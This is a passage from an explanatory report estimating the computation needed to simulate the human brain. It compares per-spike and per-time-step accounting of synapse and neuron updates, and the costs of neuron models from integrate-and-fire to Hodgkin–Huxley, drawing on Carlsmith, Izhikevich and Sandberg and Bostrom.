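This total is large in large part because its event rate is ten times the 1.2 × 10^14 per second that Lennie's central values imply for the whole brain. At the lower rate, 50 FLOPs per event gives 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

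### One filter for many synapses

The 40 FLOPs per event may also be avoidable. Suppose that the synapses are linear, so that the response to several spikes is the sum of the responses to each, and that the current from every synapse decays exponentially with the same time constant, τ. A spike that arrived s milliseconds ago at a synapse with weight w now contributes w × e^(−s/τ). The neuron's total synaptic current is the sum of these contributions:

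**I(t) = w₁ × e^(−s₁/τ) + w₂ × e^(−s₂/τ) + …**

After a time step of length Δ, every s is larger by Δ, so every term is smaller by the same factor, e^(−Δ/τ). Because the factor is the same for all the terms, the program can apply it to the total:

**I(t + Δ) = e^(−Δ/τ) × I(t) + the weights of synapses where spikes have just arrived**

The program keeps one number for the whole neuron, multiplies it by a constant at each time step, and adds a synapse's weight whenever a spike arrives there, so it doesn't have to store which synapse produced which part of the current. Suppose τ is 5 milliseconds and the time step is 1 millisecond, which makes the constant 0.819. A spike arrives at a synapse with weight 2, and a millisecond later another arrives at a synapse with weight 3. A millisecond after that, calculating the two responses separately gives 2 × 0.670 + 3 × 0.819 = 3.80. With the shared variable,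 the 2 shrinks to 1.64, the second spike raises it to 4.64, and this shrinks to the same 3.80.

Sarpeshkar's filter is second-order, so its response can rise before it decays. Simulating it takes two shared variables. The program adds incoming weights to the first, which drives the second. Updating both takes four FLOPs per time step, or 4,000 FLOP/s per neuron with 1-millisecond steps. If the brain has 10^14 events per second and 86 billion neurons, the average neuron receives about 1,160 events per second, each of which needs one addition. The total is about 5,200 FLOP/s per neuron, compared with 46,500 if every event takes 40 FLOPs. For the whole brain, that is 4.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s instead of 4 × 10^15.

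Sharing a filter saves more computation when there are more events, because the computation the filter needs depends on the number of neurons rather than the number of events. At 10^15 events per second, sharing lowers the total from 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s to 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Receptors with different time courses need their own variables, but with a few types per neuron, each type would add only a few thousand FLOP/s.

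The same reasoning applies to models like Eliasmith's, in which each incoming spike is multiplied by a weight, passed through a filter and added to the neuron's input. If the filters are identical and linear, a program can get the same result by adding up the weighted spikes first and applying the filter once.

### Where sharing fails

Sharing doesn't work as well if the effect of a spike depends on where it arrives. A clear example is the NMDA receptor, which responds to glutamate, the brain's main excitatory neurotransmitter. At the resting voltage, magnesium ions block the receptor's channel, so it passes much current only if the membrane around it is already excited. The current through the receptors at one synapse is roughly:

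**current = g × B(V) × (E − V)**

Here g is the conductance without the block, B(V) is the fraction of channels unblocked at voltage V, and E is the voltage at which the current would stop. In a point neuron model, V is the same at every synapse, so the program can add up all the values of g and do the rest of the calculation once per time step. In a real neuron, V varies along the dendrites. Ten active synapses close together on one branch can help unblock each other's channels, while the same ten on separate branches may have little effect. The sum of g over the whole neuron would be the same in both cases, so it can't capture this difference.

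The remedy is to keep separate totals for each section of dendrite with its own voltage, but this soon takes a lot of computation. At 4,000 FLOP/s per section, a neuron with twelve sections already needs more arithmetic than it would at 40 FLOPs per event. Druckmann notes that the NMDA receptor's slow response also complicates the relation between a neuron's inputs and its output. How much this matters depends on what dendrites do with their inputs.

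A synapse's position matters even without NMDA receptors. Beniaguev, Shapira and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multiple Synaptic Contacts combined with Dendritic Filtering enhance Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognition capabilities* that a synapse's location on the dendrite changes the time course of its effect at the cell body. They add that one cortical neuron typically makes several contacts with another, so a single spike can have several effects with different time courses. A program could group synapses with similar time courses and give each group its own filter, but every group adds computation.

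Individual synapses can also be non-linear. If receptors still hold neurotransmitter from one spike when the next arrives, the second response is smaller, and the program has to track each synapse separately. This should rarely happen at less than one spike per second, except when a neuron fires in bursts.

Carlsmith finds it plausible that the time course of conductances affects spike timing in ways that matter for the brain's performance. Two of the experts he consulted, Zador and Adam Marblestone, thought a model could probably summarise the conductances easily or leave them out. Zador thinks spike timing matters, but not the details of how neurons generate the spikes.

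### From 1 to 100 FLOPs

Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOPs per event is a judgement, not a measured limit. It covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves some room for complicated random release and for processes that he may have missed. Synapses contain much molecular machinery that neuroscientists don't yet understand. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Blake Richards, September 20, 2019* (2019), Richards suggests that some of this machinery may mainly maintain and control a single synaptic weight, which is difficult for a cell. He considers roughly one FLOP per event reasonable, or possibly a bit more, with another order of magnitude for learning. De Schutter thinks nobody can yet put a limit on the biological detail that might matter, though he doubts that a model has to track individual neurotransmitter molecules.

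The table compares the models at 10^14 events per second. The operations for random release are mostly on bits, so that row is only approximate.

| Model of the synapse | FLOPs per event | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 1 | 10^14 |
| Fixed weight and a shared second-order filter | about 4 | 4.4 × 10^14 |
| Fixed weight and random release | about 8 | 8 × 10^14 |
| A separate filter for each event, as in Sarpeshkar's estimate | 40 | 4 × 10^15 |
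| Carlsmith's upper figure | 100 | 10^16 |

The lower-end models are sufficient if synapses are close to linear and can share their filters. Figures of 40 or more are easier to justify if each synapse has its own dynamics that affect what the brain can do. The evidence doesn't yet show how common such dynamics are.

The number of events is also uncertain, so 1 to 100 FLOPs per event gives a full range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Both ends of the range assume that a synapse needs no computation between spikes.

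## Should operations be counted per spike or per time step?

The range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for synaptic transmission comes from event-driven accounting, which counts operations only when a spike arrives. Many simulations instead divide time into short steps, often 1 millisecond long, and recompute their variables at every step. Time-stepped accounting counts these operations even when no spike arrives.

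With 1-millisecond steps, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, compared with 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events. The ratio doesn't depend on the number of synapses. If the mean spike rate is r and each step lasts Δ seconds, one synapse has r events and 1/Δ updates per second, so:

**updates per event = 1 / (r × Δ)**

With 1-millisecond steps, counting per time step gives 1,000 times as many synaptic operations as counting per spike if the firing rate is one spike per second, 6,250 times as many at Lennie's estimate of 0.16, and 10,000 times as many at 0.1. A time-stepped estimate for synapses doesn't depend on the firing rate, which removes one large uncertainty. But the modeller has to choose a step length, and steps a tenth as long make the estimate ten times larger.

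Carlsmith calls the event-driven approach the "sparse FLOPs assumption" and thinks his estimates could rise by a few orders of magnitude if it is wrong. The assumption is easy to defend for the simplest model of a synapse, a fixed weight, because the synapse adds zero when no spike arrives. It is harder to defend for neurons, because their voltages keep changing between spikes.

### Stepping the neurons but not the synapses

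A simulation can use both approaches, updating every neuron at every step and a synapse only when it receives a spike. Carlsmith gives the example of a cortical simulator that Ananthanarayanan and colleagues described in 2009. In this hybrid scheme, the computation has two parts, and Brette, Rudolph and colleagues, in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, give a formula equivalent to this one:

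**FLOP/s = N × u / Δ + N × k × r × c**

Here N is the number of neurons, u is the FLOPs per neuron update, k is the number of synapses per neuron, and c is the FLOPs per synaptic event. Shorter time steps increase only the first part.

The first part may look negligible because the brain has thousands of synapses for every neuron. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected firing decisions to be "in the noise" for this reason. But steps also outnumber spikes by a factor of thousands, which roughly cancels the difference. Take one neuron and a simple model by Eugene Izhikevich that needs about 13 FLOPs per millisecond:

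- 1,000 to 10,000 synapses at 0.1 to 1 spikes per second receive 100 to 10,000 spikes per second.
- At 1 FLOP per event, these take 100 to 10,000 FLOP/s.
- 1,000 neuron updates per second at 13 FLOPs each take 13,000 FLOP/s.

Updating the neuron therefore takes between 1.3 and 130 times as much computation as all its synapses together. At 10 FLOPs per event, the synapses take 1,000 to 100,000 FLOP/s, so they can need more or less computation than the neuron update. At 100 FLOPs per event, they need more over most of the range.

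Updating 86 billion neurons at every time step takes 1.1 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Synaptic transmission takes 10^14 FLOP/s, assuming 10^14 events per second and one FLOP per event, so the updates take eleven times as much. An estimate that counts only synaptic events can therefore miss most of the computation, even when the neuron model is simple.

Brette and colleagues give a similar example with 10,000 synapses per neuron, one spike per second and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so each neuron receives an average of one spike per step. Updating a neuron usually takes more work than adding a weight, so neuron updates probably account for most of the computation. The programs they call "clock-driven" are often hybrids in this sense. If a neuron's synapses can share a filter, the program does not need to perform 10^17 synapse updates per second.

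### When a program can skip the silence

A program can skip the interval between two spikes without any error if it has a formula for the state at the end of the interval. The leaky integrate-and-fire model, which treats the neuron as a single voltage that decays towards rest, has such a formula. In the version that Brette and colleagues use for their tests, the voltage is a number between 0 and 1, and the neuron fires when it exceeds 1. After s milliseconds without input, it has fallen to:

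**V(s) = V(0) × e^(−s/20)**

Suppose the voltage is 0.6 and the next input spike arrives 30 milliseconds later. By then the voltage has fallen to 0.6 × 0.223 = 0.134, and a synaptic weight of 0.1 raises it to 0.234. This one calculation gives the same answer as 30 one-millisecond steps. The program can't miss an output spike by skipping those steps, because the voltage only falls between inputs.

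But skipping silent periods may not save any arithmetic at the neuron. At 10^14 synaptic events per second, the average neuron receives about 1,160 spikes per second, or more than one per millisecond. If an exponential takes ten FLOPs and the rest of the update takes four, event-driven updates need about 16,000 FLOP/s. Updating the same neuron every millisecond needs one multiplication per step and one addition per incoming spike, or about 2,200 FLOP/s. An individual synapse may go several seconds without a spike, but a neuron with thousands of synapses has few silences long enough to be worth skipping.

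Event-driven programs also do extra work if synaptic currents outlast the spikes that cause them, since a neuron may then fire some time after its last input. They have to predict when each neuron will fire, keep the predictions in order and revise them whenever another spike arrives. Brette and colleagues cite exact methods for integrate-and-fire neurons with exponentially decaying synaptic currents or conductances. They say event-driven programs are less common than clock-driven ones because they are harder to write and work with fewer models.

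Some event-driven programs still do computation for silent neurons. *Collective irregular dynamics in balanced networks of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons* (2018) uses a method that finds the next event and then updates every neuron's voltage to that moment. This can work for a small network, but a brain with 86 billion neurons firing at 0.1 to 1 spikes per second would need roughly 10^21 to 10^22 voltage updates per second.

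Many neuron models have no exact formula for skipping the time between spikes. In the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which represents the ion channels that produce a spike, the voltage depends on how many channels are open, and the number of open channels depends on the voltage. The equations have no general closed-form solution, so a program has to advance them in small steps. NMDA receptors cause the same difficulty because their current also depends on voltage. Electrical synapses pass current whenever two neurons' voltages differ, so a program can't skip either neuron just because no spikes have arrived. Brette and colleagues note that when voltage also fluctuates randomly and continuously, even the simplest neuron models have no formula for the probability distribution of the next spike's timing.

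A synapse that changes between spikes doesn't necessarily have to be updated at every time step. Suppose recent activity has weakened a synapse to 60% of its full strength, and it recovers exponentially with a time constant of 500 milliseconds. If the next spike arrives one second later, the synapse will have recovered to 1 − 0.4 × e^(−2), or about 95%, of full strength. A program can calculate this when the spike arrives instead of updating the synapse 1,000 times in one-millisecond steps. It can't do this if the recovery also depends on something that varies unpredictably between spikes, such as the voltage of the nearby dendrite. Some models of learning include such changes, so counting operations per spike is less reliable for learning than for transmission.

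Skipping time steps approximately may still be good enough. Lytton and Hines (2005) gave each detailed neuron its own step length, which shortened as the voltage approached the threshold. Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that a program could add up a neuron's inputs over several steps and then work out which spikes the neuron would have fired in that period. Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate goes further. It appears to count computation for a firing decision only when the neuron fires, so it includes nothing for working out that a neuron should stay silent, beyond the arithmetic already counted at its synapses.

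### How short must the steps be?

In 1998, Hansel and colleagues found that simulations of large networks of integrate-and-fire neurons needed very short time steps to reproduce how the neurons synchronised. This was true of standard numerical methods, including the Euler method, which assumes that each variable changes at a constant rate during a step. Carlsmith gives 0.001 milliseconds as an example of such a short step. At a million steps per second, counting per time step gives 10^20 to 10^21 synapse updates per second. In the hybrid scheme, at 13 FLOPs per neuron per step, the neurons alone would take about 10^18 FLOP/s.

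A basic time-step program can mistime spikes because it checks only at the end of each step whether a neuron has reached its threshold. Two neurons that reach it at different moments within a step then appear to fire together, and the program resets both voltages at the wrong time. These small timing errors can change whether a whole network synchronises.

Better methods, such as interpolation, reduce the error without shortening every step. Interpolation estimates when the voltage crossed the threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the voltage rises from 0.96 to 1.06 during a 1-millisecond step, the neuron fired about 0.4 milliseconds into the step. This estimate takes only a few FLOPs, and the program makes it only when a neuron fires. Hansel and colleagues' result is therefore a strong argument against simple integration methods, but a weak one for counting a million steps per second across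 the brain.

A program can calculate spike times exactly while advancing in steps. This works for models with exact solutions if a step is shorter than the shortest delay between a neuron's firing and the spike's effect on another neuron. No neuron can influence another within the same step, so the program can handle each neuron separately and process its incoming spikes in order. But it has to update the neuron at every incoming spike, so Brette and colleagues suggest that "event-driven" may be a better name for this method.

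Long time steps are a particular problem for the model behind the figure of 13 FLOPs. When the neuron fires, its voltage rises towards infinity until the program cuts it off and resets it. A second variable tracks how the neuron adapts to its recent firing. *On the simulation of nonlinear bidimensional spiking neuron models* (2010) shows that fixed steps give very imprecise values for this variable at the moment of the spike, and these values affect what the neuron does next. Thirteen FLOPs per millisecond may be enough to simulate a useful neuron, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate solution of the model's equations.

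The importance of such timing errors depends on what the simulation has to reproduce. Brette and colleagues gave a single integrate-and-fire neuron the same input in an event-driven simulation and in simulations with steps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 milliseconds. The spike times soon differed, but the long-term firing statistics were the same. In a network of 225 neurons, small timing differences delayed, cancelled or created moments when most of the cells fired together.

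The differences were more serious when synapses could learn. The team used a rule that strengthens a synapse if its spike arrives shortly before the neuron fires and weakens it if the spike arrives shortly after. Suppose spikes arrive at three synapses within one step, and the second spike makes the neuron fire. A simulation with exact timing strengthens the first two synapses and weakens the third, while one that moves every spike to the end of the step strengthens all three. In the team's tests, the timing method affected the average firing rate and the distribution of weights, and some synapses strengthened in one simulation but weakened in another.

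A model of the brain may not need microsecond precision, since the brain itself has to work with noisy timing. In 2007, Izhikevich and Edelman changed one spike among millions in a simulated network, and within half a second the whole pattern of firing was different. Carlsmith thinks this kind of result is evidence against the brain relying on very precise spike times, because the brain copes with noise that shifts them. A simulation doesn't have to reproduce a particular brain's spikes, as long as it performs as well. Chris Eliasmith typically uses 1-millisecond time steps, and his models can recognise numbers and predict sequences.

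Some circuits need finer timing, such as those that barn owls use to locate sounds. A simulation could use shorter time steps for only those circuits. If 1% of neurons needed steps of 0.01 milliseconds and the rest needed steps of 1 millisecond, neuron updates would take only about twice as much computation as using 1-millisecond steps for every neuron.

### Sandberg and Bostrom's table

The best-known time-stepped estimates come from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on what it would take to simulate an entire human brain. They considered increasingly detailed levels of simulation and, where enough information was available, listed each level's number of items to update, FLOPs per item and time steps per second.

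| Level of detail | Items | FLOPs per item | Steps per second | FLOP/s in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| Spiking neurons | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| Concentrations of metabolites | 10^18 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| Concentrations of proteins and metabolites | 10^19 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
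| States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10^21 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| Individual molecules | 10^25 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

The population models in the top row have no individual spikes to count because they replace individual neurons with collective variables, such as a group's firing rate (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026, *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*). These variables change continuously, so it is natural to count operations per time step.

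The row for spiking neurons seems to contain a mistake. Multiplying 10^15 connections by 10 FLOPs and 10^3 steps per second gives 10^19 FLOP/s, not 10^18. Carlsmith notes that the entry seems inconsistent with the method used elsewhere in the table. Either 10^14 connections or 1 FLOP per connection would give 10^18. Later summaries have repeated the lower number, including AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*.

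The row for electrical activity is also ambiguous by a factor of ten. Sandberg and Bostrom give 10^3 FLOPs per millisecond for each compartment, a section of a neuron with its own voltage. That is 10^6 FLOP/s per compartment and 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain. Their 10^22 results from applying the 10^3 FLOPs to every step of 0.1 milliseconds. An entry in their appendix is too low by a factor of 1,000. It gives 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s for 10^15 Hodgkin–Huxley compartments at 1,200 FLOPs each, but Izhikevich's figure of 1,200 covers only one millisecond, so the total should be 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

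Sandberg and Bostrom wanted only a rough forecast of when computers would be powerful enough, and they estimated that a tenfold error would move the date by about five years. For an estimate of the brain's computing power, the choice of accounting matters far more than the arithmetic slip. Keeping their 10^15 connections and 10 FLOPs but counting only arriving spikes, at 0.1 to 1 per second per connection, gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Updating their 10^11 neurons every millisecond, at 13 FLOPs per update, adds 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The total is about 900 to 4,000 times smaller than the 10^19 FLOP/s their inputs imply.

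They had a practical reason to expect synapses to account for most of the computation. This was the case in one large simulation they describe, where each synapse had three changing variables: its conductance and two forms of short-term plasticity. But synapses that share a filter don't need separate conductance variables, and a formula can often bring short-term changes up to date when the next spike arrives. The 10^18 figure is therefore better evidence of what a straightforward simulation might use than of what the brain's performance requires.

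The levels that simulate molecules include chemistry that continues whether or not spikes arrive. If reproducing a neuron's behaviour required all of this chemistry, counting operations per spike would lower the estimate only slightly. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, participants thought the necessary level lay somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolites, which corresponds to 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s in the table. Carlsmith warns that strong selection effects probably influenced who attended.

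### Does sparseness save computation on real chips?

Counting per spike includes only useful operations, while a chip's advertised FLOP/s includes every operation it can perform, even multiplications by zero. In any millisecond, only one synapse in 1,000 to 10,000 receives a spike, so a program that processed every synapse each millisecond would waste at least 99.9% of its arithmetic. Carlsmith cites a white paper by the chip maker Cerebras, which estimates that hardware that can't skip zeros wastes 50 to 98% of its arithmetic in deep learning. He regards such waste as an engineering problem and sees no reason to add it to the brain's requirements.

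The brain's wiring is sparse too. Eighty-six billion neurons form 7.4 × 10^21 possible pairs, and even 10^15 synapses could connect only about one pair in seven million. A program that stored a weight for every pair would spend nearly all its operations multiplying by zero, so any practical simulation has to store only the connections that exist.

Graphics processors (GPUs) don't handle such lists efficiently. They are fastest when they apply the same operation to long blocks of neighbouring numbers, but the weights for one neuron's spikes may be scattered across memory. *Temporal Flexibility in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that time-stepped simulation runs well on GPUs because it is compatible with the usual deep learning software. A GPU may therefore perform many more operations per second when it processes every synapse than when it looks up only those that have received spikes.

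Sparse processing can still be faster. Suppose a chip reaches only 1% of its advertised rate on scattered additions but the full rate when it processes every synapse. At one spike per second and 1-millisecond steps, the sparse program does a thousandth of the operations at a hundredth of the speed, so it finishes in a tenth of the time. At 0.1 spikes per second, it finishes in a hundredth of the time. The sparse program is faster whenever the fraction of the advertised rate it reaches is larger than the firing rate times the step length (r × Δ), which is between 0.01% and 0.1% here.

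Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate networks of spiking neurons, may keep more of the saving if they are event-driven, meaning that they compute only when spikes arrive. This suits the long silences at synapses, though the chips still have to deliver each spike to thousands of destinations. Clock-driven neuromorphic chips repeat the calculation at every time step, just as a time-stepped program does.

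Carlsmith assumes sparse arithmetic when he gives a median of about 10^15 FLOP/s for a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse. A chip that reached 1% of its advertised rate on sparse arithmetic would need an advertised rate of 10^17 FLOP/s to run the model at the brain's speed.

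## What does it cost to compute when a neuron fires?

Computing whether a neuron fires can take anything from a single comparison to solving a set of equations for the ion channels in its membrane. Point neuron models, which treat the neuron as one unit with a single voltage, cover most of this range. Among the common ones, the most demanding needs about 10,000 times as much arithmetic as the simplest.

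For whole-brain totals, Carlsmith rounds the number of neurons up to 10^11, which makes the results about a sixth higher than 86 billion would.

### From a threshold to a leaking voltage

The simplest model is a threshold unit. It adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a fixed value and 0 if it doesn't. Artificial neural networks often use a close relative, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which outputs the sum itself if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

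**output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)**

The multiplications and additions are counted under synaptic transmission, so the firing decision adds only a comparison with zero. Carlsmith counts this comparison as one FLOP, although Paul Christiano told him that a comparison takes many fewer transistors than a multiplication of the same precision. Because the output represents a firing rate, a program doesn't have to recompute it every millisecond. With one update every 10 milliseconds, computing the firing decisions of 10^11 neurons takes 10^13 FLOP/s. The 10-millisecond interval is a ballpark figure taken from a model of the retina.

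A threshold unit has no memory, so an input that arrived 5 milliseconds ago can't help a new one reach the threshold. The leaky integrate-and-fire model adds memory by keeping track of the voltage, V:

**τ × dV/dt = −V + R × I**

**when V reaches the threshold, the neuron fires and V returns to 0**

Here V is the voltage above its resting level, I is the input current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ is the time constant. The term −V is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest, and R × I is the push from the input. Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds and the threshold is 15 millivolts. A steady current with R × I = 20 millivolts raises V to the threshold in 27.7 milliseconds, so the neuron fires about 36 times per second. If R × I is only 14 millivolts, V levels off at 14 millivolts and the neuron never fires.

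Most operation counts in estimates of the brain's computing power come from Izhikevich's *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (2004). For an integrate-and-fire neuron simulated in 1-millisecond steps, he counts four operations per step to update the voltage and one to compare it with the threshold. Five FLOPs per millisecond is 5,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons.

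### Adding adaptation

The integrate-and-fire neuron forgets everything when it fires. Given a steady input, it fires at a constant rate, while the most common excitatory neurons in the cortex start fast and slow down, which is known as adaptation. The adaptive exponential model, which Romain Brette and Wulfram Gerstner published in 2005, adds this and a more realistic start to the spike:

**C × dV/dt = −g × (V − E) + g × D × e^((V − T)/D) − w + I**

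**τ_w × dw/dt = a × (V − E) − w**

**when the neuron fires, V returns to a reset value and w increases by b**

The first term is the leak again, where g is the leak conductance and E is the resting voltage. C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The exponential term represents the sodium channels that open at the start of a spike. It is tiny when V is well below T and grows rapidly above it. If D is 2 millivolts, each 2-millivolt rise in V multiplies the term by about 2.7. The variable w is a current that opposes the input. It jumps by b at each spike and then fades with time constant τ_w, so a neuron that has just fired several times needs more input to fire again. The constant a makes w also respond to the voltage between spikes.

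Izhikevich's comparison came out a year before this model, so it doesn't cover the model. If an exponential counts as ten operations, as he assumes, one update takes about 24 FLOPs. With 1-millisecond steps, 10^11 neurons then need 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

Izhikevich's own model, from 2003, avoids the exponential by using a square:

**dV/dt = 0.04V² + 5V + 140 − u + I**

**du/dt = a × (b × V − u)**

**when V reaches 30 millivolts, V returns to c and u increases by d**

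V is now the actual membrane voltage in millivolts, and u replaces w. With b = 0.2 and no input, the neuron rests at −70 millivolts, where u is −14. If a sudden input lifts V to −56, the right-hand side of the first equation is −0.56, so V falls back. If the input lifts it to −54, the right-hand side is +0.64, and V climbs faster and faster until it reaches 30 and the program resets it. The threshold is therefore −55 here, but it changes with u, and so with the neuron's recent history.

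With a 1-millisecond step, updating V takes eight operations, updating u takes four, and the comparison takes one. These add up to the model's 13 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond, or 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons.

### Modelling the ion channels

In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a model that produces the spike from the movement of ions, with no reset rule:

**C × dV/dt = −36n⁴ × (V − E_K) − 120m³h × (V − E_Na) − 0.3 × (V − E_L) + I**

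The first term is the potassium current, which lowers the voltage during a spike. The second is the sodium current, which raises it, and the third is a leak. Each current stops when V equals the E in its term. The numbers 36, 120 and 0.3 are the membrane's maximum conductances for the three currents, and n, m and h are the fractions of each type of channel gate that are open. A sodium channel conducts only if three m gates and one h gate are open, which is why the equation contains m³h. If 90% of the m gates and half of the h gates are open, about 36% of the sodium channels conduct.

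Each gate variable has an equation of its own. For n it is:

**dn/dt = α(V) × (1 − n) − β(V) × n**

Closed gates open at rate α and open gates close at rate β, and both rates depend on the voltage V. When an input raises V, the m gates open quickly, sodium flows in, and V rises further. The h gates then close and the n gates open, which stops the sodium inflow, lets potassium out, and ends the spike.

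The three gate variables have six rate functions, each containing an exponential. Izhikevich counts 120 FLOPs per update, half of them for the exponentials, at ten operations each. Following the shape of a spike requires short time steps, and he uses 0.1 milliseconds. The total is 1,200 FLOPs per millisecond per neuron, or 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons.

### How far can the counts be trusted?

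The table gives the counts for these models and some in between. The rows for the threshold unit and the adaptive exponential model don't come from Izhikevich's paper.

| Model | Time step (ms) | FLOPs per ms | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold unit or ReLU | 10 | 0.1 | 10^13 |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1 | 5 | 5 × 10^14 |
| Quadratic integrate-and-fire | 1 | 7 | 7 × 10^14 |
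| Izhikevich | 1 | 13 | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| Adaptive exponential | 1 | about 24 | 2.4 × 10^15 |
| FitzHugh–Nagumo | 0.25 | 72 | 7.2 × 10^15 |
| Wilson | 0.25 | 180 | 1.8 × 10^16 |
| Morris–Lecar | 0.1 | 600 | 6 × 10^16 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 0.1 | 1,200 | 1.2 × 10^17 |

By these counts, the Hodgkin–Huxley model needs 92 times as much arithmetic as the Izhikevich model, because each update takes 9.2 times as many operations and it needs ten times as many updates. So about half the gap, on a logarithmic scale, depends on Izhikevich's choice of time steps. He assumed the Euler method for every model and picked steps that he judged reasonably accurate. Carlsmith relies heavily on the counts but warns that he has not verified them.

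Skocik and Long (2014) later tested them in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*. They solved the integrate-and-fire, Izhikevich and Hodgkin–Huxley models with three numerical methods and worked out how short the time steps had to be for an accurate solution. The integrate-and-fire model needed the least computation. The other two needed similar amounts, which contradicts the 92-fold difference.

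Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2017) extended this test in *How the Accuracy and Computational Cost of Spiking Neuron Simulation are Affected*. They gave each model constant currents that made it fire regularly, at about 70, 90 or 120 spikes per second, and tried five step lengths from 0.0001 to 1 millisecond. The reference for each model was its own solution with the shortest step and the most accurate method. They scored timing by counting the spikes within 2 milliseconds of the reference spikes and correcting for chance, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than random.

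The Izhikevich model was inaccurate at the 1-millisecond step used to get its low operation count. At the lowest current, the reference solution fired 11 times in 100 milliseconds. With 1-millisecond steps, the Euler method gave 9 spikes, and the two other methods gave 4 and 13. Euler steps of 0.1 milliseconds gave the right number of spikes but a timing score of only 0.19, which rose to 1 with steps of 0.01 milliseconds. The errors come mainly from the imprecise reset after each spike, and they add up over successive spikes.

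Valadez-Godínez and colleagues recommend 0.01-millisecond steps for all the models as the best balance of accuracy and speed. They pair the Hodgkin–Huxley model with the Euler method and the Izhikevich model with a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which evaluates the equations four times per step. At those settings, the Hodgkin–Huxley model took only 24 to 40% more processor time than the Izhikevich model.

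The gap also shrinks if one counts operations at the same settings. A Runge–Kutta step for the Izhikevich model takes about 67 FLOPs, or 6,700 FLOPs per millisecond at 100 steps per millisecond, while the Hodgkin–Huxley model needs 12,000. For 10^11 neurons, the totals are 6.7 × 10^17 and 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Requiring equal accuracy therefore brings the two models within a factor of two of each other, mostly by raising the Izhikevich model's operation count.

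Processor time is a poor guide to FLOPs, though. The team wrote its programs in Python, which spends much of its time interpreting code instead of doing arithmetic, and this hides differences between models. In one test with the same method and step length, the Hodgkin–Huxley model took 3.6 times as long as the Izhikevich model but needed 9.2 times as many operations.

In *On the accuracy and computational cost of spiking neuron implementation* (Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero, 2020), the same team added random input currents and reached a stronger conclusion: the Hodgkin–Huxley model was the most accurate and efficient, and the Izhikevich model was the least efficient. They also argued that FLOP counts don't indicate how much computation a model takes in practice. But the efficiency measure in their supplementary data (2019), like the one in the 2017 study, is a normalised factor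 that compares each run with the same model's slowest run. In 2017 the Hodgkin–Huxley model got the best efficiency score even though it took the most processor time, so a good score doesn't show that a model needs fewer operations than another.

The choice of neuron model may matter less for whole networks than either side of this dispute suggests. *Simulation Neurotechnologies for Advancing Brain Research* (2016) timed networks of 500 to 100,000 cells in the simulator NEURON and found that networks of Izhikevich neurons ran only slightly faster than networks of single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons.

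These tests probably require more accuracy than a model needs to match the brain's performance. To pass, a model must follow its own equations closely while firing at 70 to 120 spikes per second, perhaps a hundred times the average neuron's rate. The tests are a good reason to stop treating 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s as the computation needed for accurate Izhikevich neurons, but a weaker reason to raise the estimate for the brain.

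### Firing rates or exact times?

In the test with 0.1-millisecond Euler steps, the Izhikevich neuron fired the right number of spikes at the wrong times. The 130 FLOPs per millisecond used in that test were therefore enough only if other neurons respond to the number of spikes in some period and not to their timing.

Neuroscientists have not settled how much the exact timing of spikes matters beyond their rate. Many results in the field concern rates, and some neural prostheses, which translate brain activity into commands for a device, use only rates. The system that Hochberg and colleagues described in 2012 counted spikes in periods of 20 or 100 milliseconds. But some sensory systems clearly use timing to within a millisecond or less. In the salamander's retina, for example, precise spike times carry information about visual patterns.

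A neuron responds differently each time an experimenter repeats the same stimulus. A common argument for rates is that if the spike times vary a lot across repetitions and the spike count varies less, the count is the better carrier of information. Romain Brette objected in 2015 that the variation may not be noise. The rest of the brain is in a different state at each repetition, so the neuron may be responding exactly to inputs that the experimenter doesn't control. Carlsmith finds the argument for rates plausible but hard to make rigorous, and guesses that rates are enough in many contexts but not all.

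At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, a neuron almost never fires in a given 10-millisecond window. The brain can recognise an object in a fraction of a second, too quickly for most neurons to express a rate through repeated spikes. A rate code at these speeds therefore has to average over many neurons. That would make the ReLU a better model of a group of similar neurons than of one cell, and 10^13 FLOP/s might even be too high.

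### Does every time step need a firing decision?

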